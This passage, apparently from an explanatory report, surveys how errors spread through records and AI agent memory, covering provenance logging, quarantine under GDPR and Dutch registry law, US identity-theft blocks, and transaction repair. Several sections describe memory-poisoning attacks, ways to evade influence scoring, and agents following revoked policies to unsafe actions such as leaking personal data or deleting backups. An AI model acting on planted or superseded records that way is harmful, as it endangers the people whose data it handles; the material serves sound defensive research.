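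*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in an agent's history by the evidence for them. The software can record that an agent retrieved a note and then wrote a report. Whether the note changed the report has to be inferred, by running the task again without the note or by tracking how information flows through the system. The agent may also declare a link by citing the note, but that is the weakest evidence, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

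More detailed logs don't solve this, since they show only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. For a system that will be audited later, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on people to judge whether the evidence supports each claim.

Replaying the task with one note removed can miss a bad record that has been copied. Suppose the ten notes include two copies of the claim that Bakker is an impostor. If you remove either copy and run the task again, the agent writes the same report because the other copy is still there. Neither copy appears to matter, although the report depends on having at least one of them. To catch this, you would have to remove notes in pairs, and ten notes make 45 pairs. More copies would require still more runs. A model's answers can also vary even when its input stays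 the same.

### What agent systems log today

Current tools can log user requests, searches, tool calls and their results, and memory reads and writes. Judging a stored entry is less well supported. Wang and colleagues rated seven memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. All seven supported writing and retrieval at least partly, but none fully supported handling conflicting entries or checking entries against evidence.

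The survey recommends that every memory entry include its source, time, author, supporting evidence, confidence level and update history. The entry should also show whether the agent copied, summarised or inferred it. That label would have helped in the tests where memory products turned a passing remark about a colleague's access rights into an unqualified statement, because a later reader could have seen that a model had reworded the remark.

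A log is also only as reliable as whoever keeps it. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of existing tracing tools and found no mention of protection against someone altering the log afterwards. This matters most when the auditor and the company that runs the agent are on opposite sides of a dispute.

### Suspecting everything

One cautious approach is to mark a new record as suspect if the agent retrieved even one suspect record while writing it. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) include this rule among three ways to link records, and note that it misses the fewest real links but produces the most false ones.

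The false ones add up quickly. Take a store of 1,000 records, one of which is bad, and let an agent retrieve 10 records at random each time it writes a new one. If a share $s$ of the store is already suspect, the chance that the new record becomes suspect is about

$$1-(1-s)^{10}.$$

The chance that a new record is suspect starts at 1 per cent. It reaches 40 per cent once 5 per cent of the store is suspect, and each new suspect record raises it further. By the time the store has doubled to 2,000 records, about 14 per cent of it, or some 280 records, is suspect on average. This share depends heavily on how soon the agent first retrieves the bad record, and in eight cases out of ten it is between roughly 4 and 24 per cent. (A simpler calculation that ignores random variation gives 17 per cent.) At 4,000 records, more than half of the store is suspect on average.

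If each new record actually rests on just one of the ten that the agent retrieved, then on average only two of the 2,000 records are bad, the original and one derived from it. Somebody would have to check about 280 records to find them.

The result depends heavily on how many records the agent reads at a time. If it retrieves three instead of ten, the rule marks an average of only about 8 of the 2,000. Real agents usually search by similarity rather than at random, so the marked records would probably cluster around one subject. At Bakker's bank, the rule might leave most other customers' records unmarked but mark nearly everything about her, including the note that she showed her passport.

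### Counting only the strong links

Ouyang and Hou also describe a less drastic approach, in which a second language model scores how much each retrieved record influenced the new one, from 0 to 1. The system counts a link only if its score is above a threshold. (Another method measures how much attention the model paid to each record while writing, but that requires access to the model's internal calculations.)

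The difficulty is choosing the threshold. In one scripted test, the score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 per cent with each step along a chain of derived records:

| Step in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score of the link | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the system follows the first four links and misses the fifth. The record at the end of the chain then looks clean, and so does anything an agent derives from it alone. A threshold of 0.1 keeps all five links but also lets in more links to records that had little influence. The researchers set these scores in advance, so the test shows how a threshold can fail, but not how quickly a real model's scores would fall.

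If no link passes the threshold, the system treats the new record as trusted. Someone who plants a record could exploit this by wording it so that the scoring model gives it a low score. Ouyang and Hou format the model's input to make this harder. They also point out that a company could instead distrust records without a strong link, though this would cause more false alarms.

### Knowing only who wrote it

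Some systems record only who wrote an entry, without tracking which earlier records influenced it. They may add a digital signature, a code that proves who wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it since. The signature exposes a forged entry, but a record derived from a bad one can have a valid signature and still repeat the mistake.

Ouyang and Hou demonstrated this with an agent that summarised an outside company's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. A system that checked only signatures listed no inputs for the summary and labelled it trusted, because the summary had a valid signature from the user's account. Their system kept the link to the document, so the summary still counted as outside material. The fraud report on Bakker would also pass a signature check, since the bank's fraud agent did write it.

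*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *provenance collapse* for a store whose records nobody can trace to their origin. In the paper's example, an agent retrieves a fact with no indication of its writer, source system or time. Anyone investigating an error in such a store can see that a record is there but not how it got in.

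Their solution is a shared memory service called MemClaw, which stores each record's writer, source system, history of changes and the records it was derived from. To test it, they wrote 50 chains of four records about invented technical incidents. Each chain began with an observation, followed by a hypothesis, a fix and a check that the fix had worked, and each later record named the one before it. Starting from the last record, the test program traced all 50 chains back to the first record, with the right writer at every step. Tracing a chain typically took about 1.2 seconds.

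This is good evidence that a working service can store and return such links. But the test program supplied the links, so the service never had to work out what had influenced a record. Each record also had at most one parent, and the program only followed links backwards, whereas a repair has to follow them forwards to find everything that a mistake affected.

Even simple chains broke in earlier runs because the service accepts at most 10 writes a second from each customer. When it rejected a record in the middle of a chain, the rest of the chain was lost. Margalit and colleagues fixed this by making the test program write more slowly. A busy company would need to resend rejected records with their links.

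Two of their other tests also matter for tracing mistakes. In one, searches returned records that the searching agent was not supposed to see in 72 of 164 attempts. A list of who had permission to read a bad record would therefore not show who had actually read it, and only a log of reads would. (A later test with different records found no such leaks between groups in 80 attempts.)

The other test used pairs of contradictory statements, such as two different locations for the same service. In all 90 cases where the memory accepted both statements, it marked the older one as outdated. But it rejected 206 of the 400 writes, mostly because they looked like duplicates. Repetitive wording in the test caused some of these rejections, but real corrections are also at risk because they often differ from the mistake by a single word. "Bakker is alive" and "Bakker is dead" are nearly the same sentence,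 so a duplicate filter may discard whichever arrives later.

### Scoring the writers

A system that stores who wrote each record can also track how reliable each writer has been. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a shared memory for AI agents that does this. Consistent records raise a writer's trust score, while contradictory or suspicious ones lower it. A writer whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer add or delete records. Each record also keeps the score its writer had when it was written.

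Bhardwaj tested the scores on simulated agents that each performed 200 operations. Every agent started at 0.67. Honest agents ended at about 0.95, and an agent that wrote false records throughout ended at 0.05. A third kind behaved well for 100 operations and then began writing contradictory records, and its score fell from 0.90 to 0.25. No honest agent fell below the threshold. These results apply only to the formula used in the test. The paper also describes a different formula, in which every agent starts at 1.

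The scores separate writers who are often wrong from those who rarely are, but most honest mistakes come from reliable writers. For example, the American death file would score close to 1 on its share of correct entries, even though thousands of living people were wrongly added to it in 2025.

Penalizing contradictions can also punish the wrong writer. As with protein labels, once a mistake has spread, the correct record looks like the error, so the only agent that correctly records Bakker as alive could lose its good score.

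Writer scores don't reveal derived records either. The system keeps a history of edits to each record but not a list of the records it was derived from. The system could quickly find everything an unreliable agent wrote, but not what other agents concluded from it.

### When the trusted source is wrong

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests what happens when an agent's memory relies on labels for where records came from. The label depends on the channel a record came through. Statements from the user count as trusted, while web pages, tool results and other agents' entries do not. The label does not indicate whether a statement is true, and nobody has to know that to assign it.

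When the memory ranks search results, it scores how well each record matches the question and uses these labels to add a bonus for trusted channels. In the test, planted false statements made up 1.2 per cent of the records and reduced the share of correct answers from 85 to 30 per cent. At the normal setting, the bonus made no measurable difference because the planted statements matched the wording of the questions closely enough to outweigh it.

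A larger bonus raised the share of correct answers from 32 to 70 per cent in a test where most of the untrusted records were harmless. In another test, where the correct answers had arrived through untrusted channels, the search returned no record with the needed evidence for any of 120 questions, and only 4 per cent of the answers were correct. Karunanidhi concludes that no size of bonus would work in both situations, and suggests reserving some places in the search results for each kind of source instead.

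Bakker's case resembles the second test. The false date of death comes from the population register, the bank's most trusted source, while the correct information comes from a customer on the telephone. Complete provenance would correctly show that a registry clerk entered the death and that the bank copied it that night. It would not reveal the mistyped digit unless it also led back to the document the clerk was copying from, which has Maria Jansen's name on it.

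## Can a suspect record be held back while it is checked?

Suppose Ruth Bakker has telephoned her bank to say she is alive, but hasn't yet taken her passport to a branch. The registry needs a few days to find the document that the clerk copied from. Meanwhile, the bank can keep using the date of death, flag it as doubtful, hide it from staff and software, or delete it. A flag leaves the decision to whoever reads the record next, whereas a hidden record can't affect decisions until the bank restores it. Flagging and hiding are both forms of *quarantine*, which means keeping a suspect record but preventing or limiting its use.

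The best choice depends on what each mistake would cost. If Bakker is alive and the bank goes on using the date, she can't pay her rent. If she is dead and the bank ignores the date, the caller may be an impostor who will empty her account. Say that a wrongly frozen account costs €600, that hiding a true date of death for a week costs an average of €200 in fraud, and that deleting a true one costs €5,400 because nobody will look into it again. A check takes a week, costs €20 and always finds the truth. If $p$ is the probability that the date is false, the expected costs in euros are

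$$\text{use: } 600p, \qquad \text{hide and check: } 20+200(1-p), \qquad \text{delete: } 5400(1-p).$$

Hiding the date is cheapest if the probability $p$ that it is false is between 27.5 and 99.6 per cent. Deletion saves only the cost of the check, so it makes sense only if the bank is almost certain that the date is false. These figures are invented, and a slow check changes them. If the check takes ten weeks and the fraud costs ten times as much, the bank should keep using the date unless it is at least 78 per cent likely to be false.

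### Restricted data under European law

People in the European Union can ask an organisation to quarantine data about them. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, calls this restriction of processing. Thomas Helbing's *Restriction of Processing (Article 4(3) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, gives the legal definition as marking stored personal data to limit their future processing.

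The law's *Article 18 Right to restriction of processing* lists four grounds for restriction. If a person contests the accuracy of the data, the restriction lasts while the organisation checks it, and if they object to the processing, it lasts while the organisation considers the objection. Under the other two grounds, a person can ask for restriction instead of erasure when an organisation has processed their data unlawfully, or can make the organisation keep data they need for a legal claim.

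Bakker might want this protection, because the false date in the bank's file is evidence of why it froze her account. According to *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, an organisation may store restricted data but needs the person's permission for most other uses, including deletion. The text of Article 18 reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal also allows use without permission for legal claims, to protect another person's rights, or for important public interests. The bank might rely on the rights of others, since an impostor would be stealing from Bakker's heirs if she were dead. It would have to tell her before lifting the restriction.

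One of the regulation's recitals, or explanatory passages, describes how to restrict data. According to the text quoted by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, an organisation can move the data to a different system, make it unavailable to users or take it off a website. Automated systems should in principle use technical means to prevent the data from being processed further or changed, and they should clearly indicate the restriction. A note asking staff to be careful would not normally be enough.

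When someone contests a record's accuracy, the ICO's *Right to restrict processing* recommends that organisations restrict the data while they consider its accuracy, without waiting for a separate request. This doesn't help people who don't know about a record, because they can't contest it.

### The Dutch "under investigation" mark

The Dutch civil registry uses a weaker form of quarantine. Public bodies must normally use the facts it records. Under its governing law, Staatsblad's *Wet basisregistratie personen* (2013), a municipality that is investigating whether a fact is wrong marks it, and public bodies then no longer have to use it. A public body that has reasonable doubts about a fact must report them to the municipality, and once it does, it no longer has to use that fact either. A pension official who doubts that Bakker is dead can therefore report the doubt and look at other evidence.

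According to the Dutch interior ministry's instructions for checking addresses, *Adresonderzoek BRP* (2023), the mark does not forbid anyone to use the address. It has no legal effect of its own, but an office that sees it may hold up an application or start its own inquiry.

When a public body reports a doubt, the municipality has five working days to reply that it has either placed the mark or already settled the matter. The ministry recommends phoning or emailing first, because no mark is needed if staff can settle the question within those five days. During an investigation, staff should normally consult at least two sources, such as an employer and a health insurer. If they establish that somebody has left an address but not where the person went, they can record this for other offices to see.

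The mark can help people as well as harm them. In its reply to the Council of State, published in Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State* (2023), the ministry gives the example of new residents who have trouble getting benefits because the previous resident has not reported moving out. Once the mark is there, the tax authority knows about the investigation and can leave the previous resident's income out of its calculation.

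The Council, which advises the government on draft laws, was more worried about people whose address is correct. A public body may stop their benefits because of the mark, or they may not receive a voting card. The Council pointed out that nobody oversees how the registry's many users treat the mark. Municipalities are supposed to finish an investigation within six months, but nothing happens if they don't, so the mark can stay much longer. The mark may also be based only on a statistical profile, such as one that selects people who move often.

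The Council proposed that municipalities should remove the mark after a fixed time if they had not yet investigated. The ministry replied that municipalities judge each case, may not place the mark automatically and must inform the person. It promised to study the effects of an expiry date. Such a date would help people whose address was correct all along, but it would hurt the new residents in the ministry's example, because the wrong entry would become authoritative again without having been checked.

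### Blocking debts from identity theft

In the United States, an ordinary disputed debt stays in the credit file while the bureau investigates. If the debt was caused by identity theft, the U.S. Code's *Block of information resulting from identity theft* (2024) requires the bureau to stop reporting it within four business days of receiving proof of the consumer's identity, a copy of an identity theft report, a list of the entries concerned, and a statement that they don't relate to any transaction by the consumer. The bureau must also promptly notify the furnisher.

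The bureau can refuse or lift a block if it reasonably determines that the request was a mistake or relied on a material misrepresentation, or that the consumer got goods, services or money from the transaction. Blocked information stays in the bureau's records, and the law does not require the bureau to keep it from the police.

According to TransUnion's *Fraud Victim Rights*, a business that has notice of a block also may not sell or transfer the debt or place it for collection. If Dana Cole's $1,500 debt had come from identity theft, Northfield Bank could not lawfully have sold it to Harbor Recovery after receiving the notice. This rule keeps a deleted debt from reappearing under a new collector's name.

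Credit bureaus have not always followed these rules. In the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 32* (2024), examiners reported deficiencies in how the bureaus handled blocks. *Spring 2024 Supervisory Highlights*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, notes that some blocks were late. The law firm Orrick (2024) adds that some bureaus automatically refused requests, using criteria too broad to support a reasonable decision, and did not properly notify the people refused. Victims of human trafficking have a similar right, but bureaus missed the deadline or blocked only some of the entries. These findings do not show how often the failures happened.

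A fast block also attracts people who want to hide real debts. The FTC obtained an order against a company trading as Alex Miller Credit Repair, which it accused of filing fake identity theft reports to explain negative items in customers' files. Space Coast Daily's *FTC* (2026) reports the agency's warning that knowingly filing a false report is a crime. Bureaus have reason to be suspicious, because a lender who can't see a real default may lose money. But if bureaus use broad automatic rules to refuse requests, they also turn away genuine victims.

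### Agents that follow revoked policies

Many memory systems for AI agents use *soft revocation*, which marks a record as invalid but leaves it in the store, so it remains available for audits and questions about the past. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether the mark keeps agents from acting on the record.

The study compared five systems, Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee, in nine scenarios. In eight, an old policy allowed something harmful, such as staff sending personal data to outside companies, and a new one prohibited it. In the ninth, the revoked record was a direct instruction to grant access. An agent searched the memory with an ordinary question and then chose between a safe and an unsafe action. It saw the text of the records but not their dates or marks, which is how applications usually work. Each of nine models ran every scenario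 ten times, for a total of 810 trials per system.

In the main test, the researchers wrote the old policy into the store as already revoked. Zep doesn't allow this, so they included it only in a later test. LangMem and Cognee kept no revoked record, and Mem0 filtered it out by default. Graphiti returned the old policy in every scenario and ranked it above the new one, as did Mem0 with its filter switched off. Agents using Graphiti or unfiltered Mem0 took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials.

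| Defence | Unsafe actions (% of trials) |
|---|---:|
| None | 43.1 |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2 |
| Check on the action the agent chose | 18.1 |
| Filter at the store | 0 |

The instruction did little because the agents couldn't tell which policy had been replaced. With Gemma 3 27B, unsafe actions rose from 39 to 43 per cent. The check on the agent's choice missed many unsafe actions, although the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which a real product would not have. The filter worked because the old policy never reached the agent.

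Marking a suspect record protects people only if the software that reads the store enforces the mark. The clearest evidence comes from Mem0. With the same stored data, switching off the filter led to unsafe actions in 39 of the 81 combinations of model and scenario, and made none safer.

The 43.1 per cent rate depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. The rate was 81 per cent in the four scenarios where the agent's instructions contained no rule on the matter, and 13 per cent in the five where they prohibited the unsafe action. One scenario about deleting backups produced 83 of the 116 unsafe actions in those five. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much a rule helps. Between models, the rate ranged from 15 per cent for Grok-4-Fast to 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no clear link to capability.

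### Marks that are missing, hidden or ignored

Mem0's default filter enforced revocation in this test, so Shen and colleagues go too far when they claim in their abstract that no system does so by default. Their conclusion that no system enforces revocation in every case is better supported, and they found three ways enforcement can fail.

Graphiti lets applications see the mark on revoked records, but its default search still returns those records. A developer can filter them out, but has to apply the filter to every search. Zep uses the same engine and also returns revoked records, but it doesn't let applications see the mark, so developers can't filter by it.

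Sometimes the store never marks the old record as revoked. In another test, the researchers gave the systems ordinary text in which a single sentence was the only sign that one policy had replaced another. The software had to notice the contradiction and revoke the old policy itself. Mem0, LangMem and Cognee failed in all nine scenarios and stored both policies as current. Graphiti recorded the revocation in four scenarios and Zep in six.

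The reasons differ between systems. Mem0 added the new policy without retiring the old one. LangMem does not consistently overwrite old entries when it consolidates its memory, and Cognee does not check for contradictions between individual facts. Zep splits a policy into several linked statements and may revoke only some of them.

Agents did not always act unsafely when a mark was missing. When the revocation was in the text, they took the unsafe action in 10 per cent of trials with Graphiti, 5 per cent with Cognee and 45 per cent with Zep. The figures for Graphiti and Cognee may be low because the stored text sometimes still mentioned the replacement, which agents could read even though they never see a mark kept outside the text.

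### A guard that looks for contradictions

Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks search results before the agent sees them, to catch revocations that nobody has marked. It removes marked records and then compares the others in pairs. It treats two records as being about the same subject if they share at least 45 per cent of the content words in the shorter one. It treats them as conflicting if they also contain opposite words, different numbers or a different count of negations.

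When two records conflict, the guard withholds the older one. If their order is unknown, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version inferred the order from the search ranking. On a store without dates or marks, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised unsafe actions from 0 to 100 per cent.

When the store had marked the old policy, the guard did as well as the filter. When the revocation was only in the text, the guard prevented all unsafe actions with Mem0, while the filter had let through 5 in one configuration and 24 in the other, out of 810 trials each. With Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315.

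The guard also withheld 22 of the 132 current records that the systems returned in this test, because two true statements can look like a contradiction. For example, the invented rules "Card payments above €500 need a PIN" and "Card payments above €2,000 need a phone call" share many words but contain different numbers, so the guard would hide the older one, although both apply. Agents using Graphiti or Cognee took slightly more unsafe actions with the guard than without any defence.

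### When the agent saves its decision

A filter that removes the old policy does not remove conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by saving the decisions of agents that had followed the old policy. When they wrote each decision to the store as an explicit record, it counted as current and had no mark. Three new agents then worked on related tasks, one after another. Even with the filter on, the first agent took the unsafe action in 72 per cent of runs and the last in 83 per cent.

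When Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, only 22 of 358 remained as active records, so the effect was much smaller. The new agents took the unsafe action in 8 to 13 per cent of runs. A company that deliberately saves its agents' decisions should expect rates closer to the higher figures.

Asking a second agent to review the decision gave little protection. In another experiment, one agent carried out a task, and a reviewer whose instructions did not include the first agent's decision had to find out what the policy required. When the first agent had acted unsafely, the reviewer chose the same action in 96 per cent of runs. It still chose that action in 82 per cent of runs when the first agent saved nothing, because the reviewer's own search returned the same revoked policy. When the researchers applied the filter to every agent's searches, no agent acted unsafely.

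Blocking dangerous commands didn't solve the problem either. In four further scenarios with simulated tools, agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. A safeguard that refused dangerous commands didn't change that number, because the old policy led agents to actions that the safeguard didn't recognise as dangerous. Filtering the memory reduced the number to 8.

### Holding new entries back

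An organisation can also keep a doubtful entry out of the shared store until somebody has checked it. Other systems then can't ignore a mark on the entry or draw conclusions from it, because they haven't received it.

In the Dutch registry, a municipality that doubts a notice of a move can hold it while it checks whether the notice is plausible, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties. The municipality should aim to finish within four weeks, and then either enter the new address or send a formal refusal, which the person can challenge. The registry law also requires officials to check a sworn statement about events abroad, such as a marriage, before using it. They must compare it, as far as possible, with the registry and, if necessary, with other registers or documents.

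While a notice waits, the old address stays in the register and public bodies normally have to keep using it, even if the person has moved. The municipality can reduce the harm by marking the old address as under investigation. If it later accepts a notice that the person filed on time, it enters the actual date of the move, so the register doesn't show the person at the old address during the weeks of waiting. An office that made a decision during those weeks will still have used the wrong address.

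AI agents can write far more entries than people can check. Suppose the agents at Bakker's bank write 200 notes a day. If each note waits two days for approval, about 400 are waiting at any time. If staff can check only 150 a day, the queue grows by 50 every day and the wait lengthens. The bank could let routine notes through and hold only those that accuse a customer or would freeze an account. Automatic checks, such as MAPLE-Guard's check on entries moving into shared memory, are faster than human review.

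A holding area also delays corrections. If the note that Bakker showed her passport is still waiting for approval while the older note about an impostor is already in the store, the fraud agent will read only the older note. To prevent this, the bank could suspend the older note as soon as a contradictory one enters the queue, and have an employee check them together.

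## How does a correction reach the copies and the decisions made from them?

Once the registry has found the document with Maria Jansen's name on it, a clerk removes the death from Ruth Bakker's entry and enters it under Jansen's number. That fixes the record, but somebody still has to update the copies, such as the date of death in the bank's customer file. Somebody also has to review the decisions that relied on the date, such as stopping the pension and rejecting the loan.

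Different people usually do these three tasks, and finishing one does not start the next. The Dutch agencies cancelled Mrs M.'s fines but left the vehicle record wrong, so new fines followed. In two of the audited American cases, officials removed a false death entry but never updated the payment record.

### Undoing whatever read the bad record

Databases group their work into transactions, sets of reads and writes that take effect either completely or not at all. In 2002, Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu published a method for repairing a database after a malicious transaction. It undoes the bad transaction and those it affected, and keeps the rest. Restoring an old backup would also remove the damage, but it would erase every correct entry made since the backup.

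A transaction is affected if it read something written by the bad transaction or by another affected one. To find all the affected transactions, the software goes through the log in time order and keeps a list of tainted items. Here are four transactions at Bakker's bank, where $x$ is her date of death, $y$ her fraud-risk score, $z$ her overdraft limit and $w$ a loan offer.

| Transaction, in time order | Reads | Writes | Tainted afterwards | Repair |
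|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 enters the false date of death | – | $x$ | $x$ | Undo |
| T2 calculates the risk score | $x$ | $y$ | $x, y$ | Undo |
| T3 calculates a loan offer from the overdraft limit | $z$ | $w$ | $x, y$ | Keep |
| T4 cuts the overdraft limit because of the score | $y$ | $z$ | $x, y, z$ | Undo |

The bank has to undo T4 because it read a score that depended on the date of death, even though it never read the date itself. T3 read the overdraft limit before T4 changed it, so the loan offer stands. If T3 had run after T4, the bank would have had to undo the offer too. The log therefore has to show the order of events as well as which data each transaction used.

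The software then works backwards and restores the earlier values of $z$, $y$ and $x$. If an employee has since seen Bakker's passport and set a new overdraft limit without using the score, the repair does not change the new limit.

Luenam and Liu's *ODAM* describes a version of the method that assesses and repairs damage in a commercial database while the database keeps running. It relies on an intrusion detector to identify the malicious transactions. The repair doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it would work just as well on a clerk's typing error once someone had identified it. The method also needs a record of what each transaction read, but ordinary database logs are designed for crash recovery and usually record only writes.

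When the bad record stopped something from happening, the system has to redo the work that relied on it. The monthly pension run read Bakker's date of death and paid her nothing. There is no payment to undo, so the pension system has to run the calculation again with the right data.

### Passing repairs between organisations

The bank can't undo a transaction in the credit bureau's database. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system built for cases like this, where separately run web services have acted on one another's data.

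Each service that runs Aire logs its requests, responses and database accesses, and keeps old versions of its data. When an administrator identifies a bad request, Aire rolls back the data it changed and reruns the later requests that depended on that data, leaving out the bad one. If the rerun shows that the service sent something wrong to another service, Aire sends a repair message. There are four kinds, illustrated here as if all the organisations in Bakker's case ran Aire:

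| Repair message | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace an earlier request | The bank sent the fraud database a high risk score and now sends the right one. |
| Delete an earlier request | The bank withdraws a report that someone was impersonating Bakker. |
| Create a request that should have happened | The pension system sends the bank the payment order it left out in March. |
| Replace an earlier response | The register tells the bank that its answer about Bakker should have shown no death. |

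Every request and response carries an identifier that both services keep, so the other service can match a message to the event it refers to. A newly created request must also be placed in the past. Because the services share no clock, the sender specifies two earlier requests that the new one should run between.

Aire has no central coordinator because separate organisations don't share a system they all trust to change their records. Each service repairs its own data immediately and queues messages for any service it can't reach, so an attacker can't hold up the whole repair by involving a server that never answers. If a rerun needs an answer from another service, Aire treats the request as timed out, carries on, and repairs the result again when the answer arrives.

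A repair message could be an attack, since it is a request to change another organisation's history. Each service therefore decides which repairs to accept. In the tests, a service accepted a repair only on behalf of the user who had made the original request. If that user's login permission has expired, the message stays pending until the user renews the permission.

While a correction spreads, some services are right and others are still wrong. Chandra and colleagues argue that most web services can handle this, because a repair looks the same as a change made by another client. A service that guarantees a permanent history of versions needs more work. It can keep the old versions on one branch and put the repaired ones on another, which preserves the record of the mistake.

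Aire can also handle loops like the one between the bank and the credit bureau, provided both run it. Because each import happened at a particular time, a repair that starts at the first bad event triggers only repairs of later events, until it reaches the present. This works only if rerunning a request with the same inputs gives the same result, so Aire records values such as random numbers and reuses them.

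### How well did it work?

Chandra and colleagues knew of no serious attack that had spread through web services in this way, so they built four scenarios. In the most complex, an administrator of a login service turned on a test setting by mistake. An attacker used it to sign up as somebody else on Askbot, a question-and-answer site, and posted a question containing code. Askbot automatically copied the code to a third service, where another user downloaded it.

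The administrator used Aire to delete the request that had changed the setting. The login service then sent Askbot a corrected response. Askbot removed the attacker's account and question, and sent the third service an instruction to delete the code. In the other three scenarios, a mistake in access permissions let an attacker corrupt linked spreadsheets, and Aire restored the spreadsheets too.

When the third service was offline, the other two still repaired themselves immediately, and the code disappeared once the service came back. When it never came back, Aire notified Askbot's administrator.

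In a test with 100 legitimate users, Askbot had to rerun 105 of 2,196 requests after an attack. This took 84 seconds, compared with 178 seconds for all the original requests. Most of the 105 came from users who had viewed a list containing the attacker's question. Their own posts survived, but the pages they had seen were no longer correct.

Aire's main drawback is the overhead it adds even when there is nothing to repair. With Aire running, Askbot handled 19 per cent fewer requests per second when people were reading and 30 per cent fewer when they were posting. The logs grew by 8 to 12 gigabytes a day at full load, or roughly 3 to 4.4 terabytes a year. Adapting the programs was easier. The three services had 183,000 lines of code between them, and the researchers added only 55 to control who could request repairs.

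Aire can't repair a service that doesn't run it, and it can't repair events whose logs the administrator has deleted. The prototype also stops a service's normal work during a repair, which a bank would find hard to accept. For government registers, these limits matter more than the processing overhead, because hundreds of organisations would have to adopt compatible software and keep their logs for years.

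### When there is nothing left to undo

Aire can remove the attacker's question, but it can't recall the daily summary email quoting it that Askbot had already sent to users. Instead, Aire sent the administrator a notice of what the summary should have contained. This is a compensating action, which makes up for an earlier action without erasing it.

Payments, refusals and deportations all need compensation because they change things outside the database. Suppose Bakker's pension is €1,400 a month and she misses three payments. After the correction, the pension office has to send her the €4,200 it owes. That doesn't cover the €150 her landlord may have charged for late rent, and the office can't give back her flat if she has lost it.

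The correction also creates a problem for Jansen's family. Her pension kept arriving after her death, and her heirs may have spent it on the funeral. The office can ask them to pay the money back, even though they made no mistake.

A refusal is harder to put right than a missed payment, because nobody knows for certain what would have happened otherwise. The bank can look at Bakker's loan application again but might still reject it because of her income. If it approves the loan, somebody else may already have bought the flat she wanted. After a wrongful deportation, a government can cancel the order and pay for a flight back, but the person may have lost a job or months with their children.

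Someone therefore has to judge what each affected person has lost. A dependency log can list the cases to review, but it can't determine how much each person lost.

### The duty to tell recipients

European data protection law covers the first two tasks more fully than the third. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed. Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased on certain grounds, for example if an organisation no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. The right to erasure does not apply where the organisation needs the data for a legal obligation, a public task or a legal claim. Bakker needs the right to correction for the register, which has to keep an entry about her.

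Article 19 requires an organisation that corrects, erases or restricts personal data to tell each recipient to whom it has disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person whose data it is asks, the organisation must also name the recipients. The regulation doesn't count public authorities as recipients when they receive data for a particular inquiry under EU or national law. If tax investigators had requested Bakker's file for such an inquiry, Article 19 would not require the bank to send them the correction.

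The duty works one step at a time. The registry notifies the bank, the bank notifies the fraud database, and the fraud database notifies the insurer. If each notice has a 90 per cent chance of arriving and leading to a correction, the insurer's record gets fixed only 73 per cent of the time. The bank must also realise that the new date changes Bakker's risk score, because the fraud database received the score, not the date.

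An organisation can notify recipients only if it knows who they are, and the Dutch tax authority had to search mailboxes to find out. If poor records make the search too laborious, an organisation may claim the exception for disproportionate effort. A court can demand more, as the American judge did when he ordered a search of all the government's watchlists for the mistake about Rahinah Ibrahim.

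Article 19 does not require a recipient to reverse a decision. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, but an honest mistake that an organisation corrects promptly may not be a breach. Bakker would probably have to rely on the pension rules for her missing payments and complain to the bank about her loan.

### Sending doubts back to the source

Notices to recipients carry information from the source to the copies. Dutch public bodies must also send information the other way, by reporting reasonable doubts about the civil registry. If a pension official reports that Bakker seems to be alive, the municipality can correct the entry for every other office that reads it. Without such a report, the official might correct only the pension office's file and leave Bakker to persuade everyone else. The duty doesn't apply to private banks, though a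 bank may be the first to meet her in person.

In *Grip op gegevens* (2019), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) followed up on recommendations it had made five years earlier. The auditors concluded that the government had not fully carried out any of those they checked. All ten basic registers had ways to improve their data, but the procedures for correcting an error still differed between registers. Some worked well. For example, anyone could report a mistake on the national map through a website and follow what happened to the report.

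The auditors found that corrections could rarely be applied retroactively. The obstacles were technical, legal and organisational, because offices had already made decisions based on the wrong data and those decisions had led to further government action. This is the same chain as T1 to T4, except that nobody had kept a log connecting the steps. None of the registers let people see online which public bodies had used their data, when and why.

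The Netherlands Court of Audit again called for a central desk, with the power to force public bodies to correct errors. The national ombudsman could raise and publicise a problem but had no powers over the registers. The court reported that the interior minister still declined to set up a desk. The organisations that ran the registers remained responsible for correcting their own errors.

On 1 January 2021, the government opened a desk for errors in government records, run by RvIG, the agency for identity data. RvIG's notice *Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties* (2021) describes a service that helps citizens, businesses and public bodies get an error corrected and repair the consequences of using the incorrect data, so its job includes decisions made from the record as well as the record itself.

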